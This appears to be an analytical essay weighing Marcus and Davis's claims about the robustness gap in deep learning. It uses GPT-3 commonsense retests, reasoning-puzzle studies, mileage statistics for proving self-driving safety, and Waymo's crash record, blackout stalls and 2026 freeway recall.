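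In a 2020 LessWrong discussion, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, one user rewrote Marcus's GPT-2 prompts as an interview with Stephen Hawking and reported that GPT-3 handled all of them well. In the transcript, though, "Hawking" says that three plates with one cookie each hold eight cookies. GPT-3 then also wrote the interviewer's next line, which corrected the answer to three. The model could evidently produce the right number, but a user who read only Hawking's answer would have got the wrong one.

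I think Gwern is right about ability and Marcus and Davis are right about robustness. If a model answers correctly one time in ten, ten attempts will include at least one correct answer about 65% of the time. A correct answer is good evidence that the model can do the task, at least where a lucky guess is unlikely, but it doesn't help someone who asks once and acts on the reply. Gwern's point still matters for the forecast that scaling won't close the gap, because if the knowledge is already in the network, developers may only need a better way to bring it out.

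### Did newer models fix the errors?

In 2022 Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 the prompts that had produced failures for Marcus. He used the results to argue that silly mistakes usually disappear within a year or two, in defense of a bet that larger image generators would soon stop making them.

| Source of the failed prompts | Passed | Doubtful | Failed again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (nine prompts) | Trophies; cookies; drinking acid; the languages of people from Mykonos and Hamburg | An anvil dropped on a foot; the language of someone from Trenton | Keys left in a pub; a broken water bottle |
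| GPT-3 (six prompts) | Grape juice; the dining table; clothes at the dry cleaner's; the lemonade | The bathing suit | Choosing a present for Jack, who already has a top |

Alexander scored this as five to seven out of nine, and four and a half out of six. He also questioned some of the tests. In one, the newer model's answer was that someone from Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish. Alexander thought this was a reasonable guess, because Americans rarely tell one another that they are fluent in English. When he asked for such a person's most likely first language, the answer was English.

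In his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded that the probability of a correct answer to any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he saw "zero qualitative change", because the models still lacked a cognitive model of the world. He also relayed Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only prompts that the old model got wrong. Such a comparison can find improvements but cannot find questions on which the new model is worse.

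Variation between runs also makes Alexander's result on the six GPT-3 prompts weaker than it looks. When a model's answers vary, some old failures will turn into successes even if the model hasn't improved. Of the four prompts that Alexander's model clearly passed, the original GPT-3 had already passed at least two, the table and the lemonade, at its other setting in August 2020. The GPT-2 comparison is stronger evidence, since it covers more prompts and a much larger change in the model.

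Developers might also have fixed the published examples one by one. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* raised this suspicion in March 2022. GPT-3 had once invented elaborate explanations for a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets, but had begun to give the same sensible answer every time. Alexander had tried to guard against such fixes by testing a similar example alongside each of Marcus's, and he found no sign of cheating. Marcus replied that nobody outside OpenAI could rule it out while the training data stayed secret.

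In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) reran their whole collection of about 80 distinct examples on a newer model, including the examples the earlier model had gotten right. According to Marcus, the newer model gave fewer wild answers and got some old questions right, but did worse on others, and the overall gain was much more modest than on Alexander's six. The comparison did not isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI had given the newer model, InstructGPT, extra training in following instructions.

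Marcus then offered a bet of his own: if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. He conceded that breaking it might take three paragraphs of prompt instead of one. This matters because if testers have to work harder and harder to find a failure, the gap is narrowing, even if they can always find one. Almost no system could meet the standard of being impossible to break, and using that standard would hide the progress that Alexander was describing.

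Alexander admitted that his pattern of better answers to old questions doesn't rule out that something is missing. Marcus was also careful about how much he claimed, and in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* he objected that Alexander had portrayed him as saying that GPT's failures "prove" that statistical AI is a dead end.

### Puzzles of adjustable difficulty

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple ran controlled tests of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on puzzles of adjustable size. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 3 disks take at least 7 moves and 10 disks at least 1,023. The models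 solved the small puzzles, but past a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that much of the collapse came from the test. The largest towers needed more moves than the models had room to write down, and some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they wrote one.

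The reply explains the failures on the largest puzzles better than those on the small ones. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about five in River Crossing, even though a solvable version with three pairs of travellers takes 11 moves. The Apple researchers suggested that the web has few worked examples of River Crossing at that size. If they are right, familiarity mattered more than length, as Marcus and Davis would predict. But the two puzzles also have different rules, and all of these models are now old.

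## Self-driving cars on public roads

Driving is a more important test of the robustness gap than those fixed-rule puzzles, because traffic is open-ended and mistakes can kill people. In a 2016 interview, which he quoted at length seven years later, Marcus said that driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty with snow, rain or anything they had not encountered before. He also expected local driving habits to cause trouble, since a car that worked among relaxed Californian drivers might not work in New York. He gave a parade as an example of an unusual event. A person who has rarely seen one can still work out that a lot of people are in the road and wait, but a car might respond wrongly if the crowd did not resemble its stored examples of pedestrians.

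Marcus and Davis told InfoQ in 2019 that a car trained in one city might do badly in another. If they are right, a faultless demonstration on a quiet road and millions of trouble-free miles in one sunny city both provide little evidence of how a car will handle storms or strange objects.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University and used to advise the US road safety regulator, calls a similar weakness "brittleness". *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) gives the examples of lane markings partly covered by snow and a traffic sign partly hidden by a branch. People use their expectations to fill in what they can't see. Cummings calls this top-down reasoning and argues that machine learning lacks it. A car seldom needs it on a well-marked road on a sunny day, which is why demonstrations in those conditions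 can be so impressive.

Engineers commonly respond to such failures by collecting more examples of whatever went wrong. Cummings calls this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" and doubts that it is practical, since each new sensor and set of conditions may need its own large dataset. Her example of a crash involving a driverless shuttle is weaker than the rest. The crash happened because a truck driver backed slowly towards the shuttle and expected it to back up too. She blames the shuttle's inability to understand the driver's intent, but the shuttle also could not drive in reverse, so understanding alone would not have let it back away.

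### How many miles would prove a car safe

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If its true rate were h deaths per mile, the chance of such a clean record would be about e^(−hn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below h, the fleet must drive until that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−hn) = 0.05, so n ≈ 3.0 / h.

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3.0 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock reach the same number with a slightly different formula in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND. They add that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

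This is the best case, since a single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below the human rate, would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, enough for about 96 deaths at the human rate.

The result also holds only for the conditions in which the fleet drove. If 1% of the 275 million miles were in snowstorms, the fleet would have driven 2.75 million miles in snow without a death. By the same formula, this would show only that its death rate in snow was below 109 per 100 million miles, a hundred times the human average. If none of the miles were in snow, they would provide no evidence about its death rate there.

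### The crash record since 2023

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to run robotaxis across San Francisco at all hours. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Cruise belonged to General Motors. Within about a week, one driverless car got stuck in concrete, and ten others lost contact with their control center and stalled in a busy street. Marcus wrote that "there's always something new", however much data the cars train on, and called it "insane" to expand everywhere without a well-tested solution to edge cases. He also said that no truly self-driving cars existed, because every one had either a safety driver on board or a person who could help it remotely. But he conceded that snow and rain had become less of a problem since 2016.

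Later in 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually stopped operating, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo kept growing, and its crash record is much better than a reader of Marcus's essay would expect.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The researchers work for Waymo, but both this study and their follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), were peer-reviewed. The follow-up covered 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles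 at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and no significant increase in any of eleven crash types.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury than among drivers in general. The reduction was 90% compared with people driving the latest cars, which have modern safety features.

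The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

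Waymo's own data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death (about three instead of about 58). The breakdown by city helps test the prediction that a self-driving car would do badly in unfamiliar places.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
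| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less from place to place than the human rate. This is fairly strong evidence that its cars can work well in more than one city, although Waymo tests in each city before opening there, so none is wholly unfamiliar by then. Both analyses favor Waymo overall, but the 90% for San Francisco is much higher than the institute's 35%. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo weights its human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, so the exact size of the benefit depends a good deal on the method.

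The data leave out much of what worried Marcus. They cover only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. The five areas get little or no snow. Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to draw a statistically significant conclusion about deaths alone, even though its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

The service has since moved beyond those five areas. In September, Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that public rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa had brought the total to 14 cities. In *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, Herger (2026) counted 15 metropolitan areas and about 4,000 to 4,500 cars by October. Waymo then added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi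 coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). Denver matters most for the robustness gap because it gets real winters, and the public service there is only now entering its first one.

### Dark traffic lights and closed freeways

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars occasionally sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that a choice was safe. With so many lights out at once, the requests piled up and cars sat waiting for responses. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it a day later.

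In January, Waymo gave state regulators no public count of the robotaxis that stalled during San Francisco's December power outage, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's supervisors held their own hearing in March, and The Voice of San Francisco reported almost 1,600 stoppages in its coverage of the hearing. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that one supervisor at the hearing described fire trucks and city buses stuck behind Waymo cars. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis also blocked one another, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order.

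The cars could usually handle a single dark traffic light. The trouble came when many cars needed help at the same moment, so the backup failed along with the main system. Millions of ordinary miles would not have revealed this problem, because only a few cars need help at once on an ordinary day. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross intersections more decisively. Cummings told Insurance Journal that regulators should make companies keep backup remote staff for such emergencies. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in the same report that an earthquake would have been a much more serious test.

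The failures on freeways were more dangerous because the cars kept moving. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars in the Phoenix and San Francisco areas drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. In *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, CBS News reports that the software repeatedly failed to recognize the closures, citing a recall notice on the website of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, nearly its entire US fleet. It also paused freeway service and prepared a software update, Miller (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*.

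Construction zones are common, and most experienced drivers recognize a closed ramp. The incidents fit Marcus and Davis's description well because a system that was good at ordinary driving made a mistake few people would make, soon after its owner began using it on a new kind of road.

Waymo's published crash rates barely reflect either episode. Blocking a fire engine without touching anything does not count as a crash, and the comparison excludes freeways. The 82% reduction can therefore be real even if the cars still fail seriously in unusual conditions.

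### What Waymo's success is evidence for

Supporters can point out that a large fleet encounters rare events often. Waymo equates its 270 million miles with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, so a situation that a person meets once in a lifetime would have come up about 300 times. Engineers can then simulate variations of it and send a fix to every car, whereas each human driver has to learn the lesson separately. On this view, engineers can use the data to solve edge cases one by one, and the remaining ones matter less and less.

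Waymo argues that its low crash rate shows its cars can handle most of the challenging situations that people face. This is only partly convincing. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States and distraction in 10%. A self-driving car avoids both problems, so it can crash far less often than the average driver on familiar streets, even if a sober, attentive person would do better in an unfamiliar situation.

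Critics respond that Waymo has made driving less open-ended for its cars. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo also chooses the cities, and people help the cars remotely in ambiguous situations. The company answers that its remote workers supply information, and that an outside audit found the practice in line with industry standards. These restrictions are sensible engineering, and they resemble those Marcus and Davis thought untrustworthy AI would need. But they make Waymo's record weaker evidence about whether its cars could drive anywhere, at any time.

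Waymo's crash record is weak evidence for scaling alone. Its cars use neural networks to interpret sensor data and predict what other road users will do, so deep learning is essential to their success. But they also use lidar and radar, which measure distances directly, and detailed maps prepared in advance. The crash figures measure the combined effect of all this, the remote staff and the choice of roads, not how much each part contributes. In a loose sense this is a hybrid system, which Marcus could count in his favor, though a stored map is very different from the built-in world knowledge that he and Davis had in mind.

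Andrej Karpathy, who directed AI work at Tesla for five years, built self-driving systems with deep learning and still regards the work as far from done. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled an almost perfect demonstration ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. He explained the delay since then as a "march of nines". Going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as getting to 90% did, and going from there to 99.9% takes as much again. The same effort removes 90 of every 100 failures at first, then nine, then fewer than one. The remaining failures are also harder to find, because a fleet has to drive ten times as far to encounter the same number of them. Karpathy's account suggests that progress will be slow but doesn't imply that it will stop, which puts him between Marcus and Davis and the more optimistic supporters of scaling.

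### The 2019 forecast

Marcus and Davis told InfoQ in 2019 that self-driving cars were "perhaps a decade or so away", which suggests about 2029. They did not define "self-driving cars". The industry's standard scale separates Level 4 cars, which need no human supervision under certain conditions, from Level 5 cars, which could drive under all conditions. According to IIHS, Waymo opened its Level 4 service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and no Level 5 car existed in July 2026.

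| Meaning of "self-driving car" | When it arrived | Score for the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carries the public without a driver in at least one chosen area | 2020 | Wrong, by about nine years |
| Does so as an ordinary service in more than a dozen cities | 2026 | Too slow, by about three years |
| Drives in all conditions | Not yet | Still open |

Marcus and Davis were too pessimistic if "self-driving car" has its everyday meaning, since most people who take a taxi with nobody at the wheel would call it one. The strictest meaning fits their argument better, because the robustness gap is about conditions that the developers did not choose. Even under that meaning, the forecast is a poor test of their case against deep learning, because they did not say which method would produce the cars.
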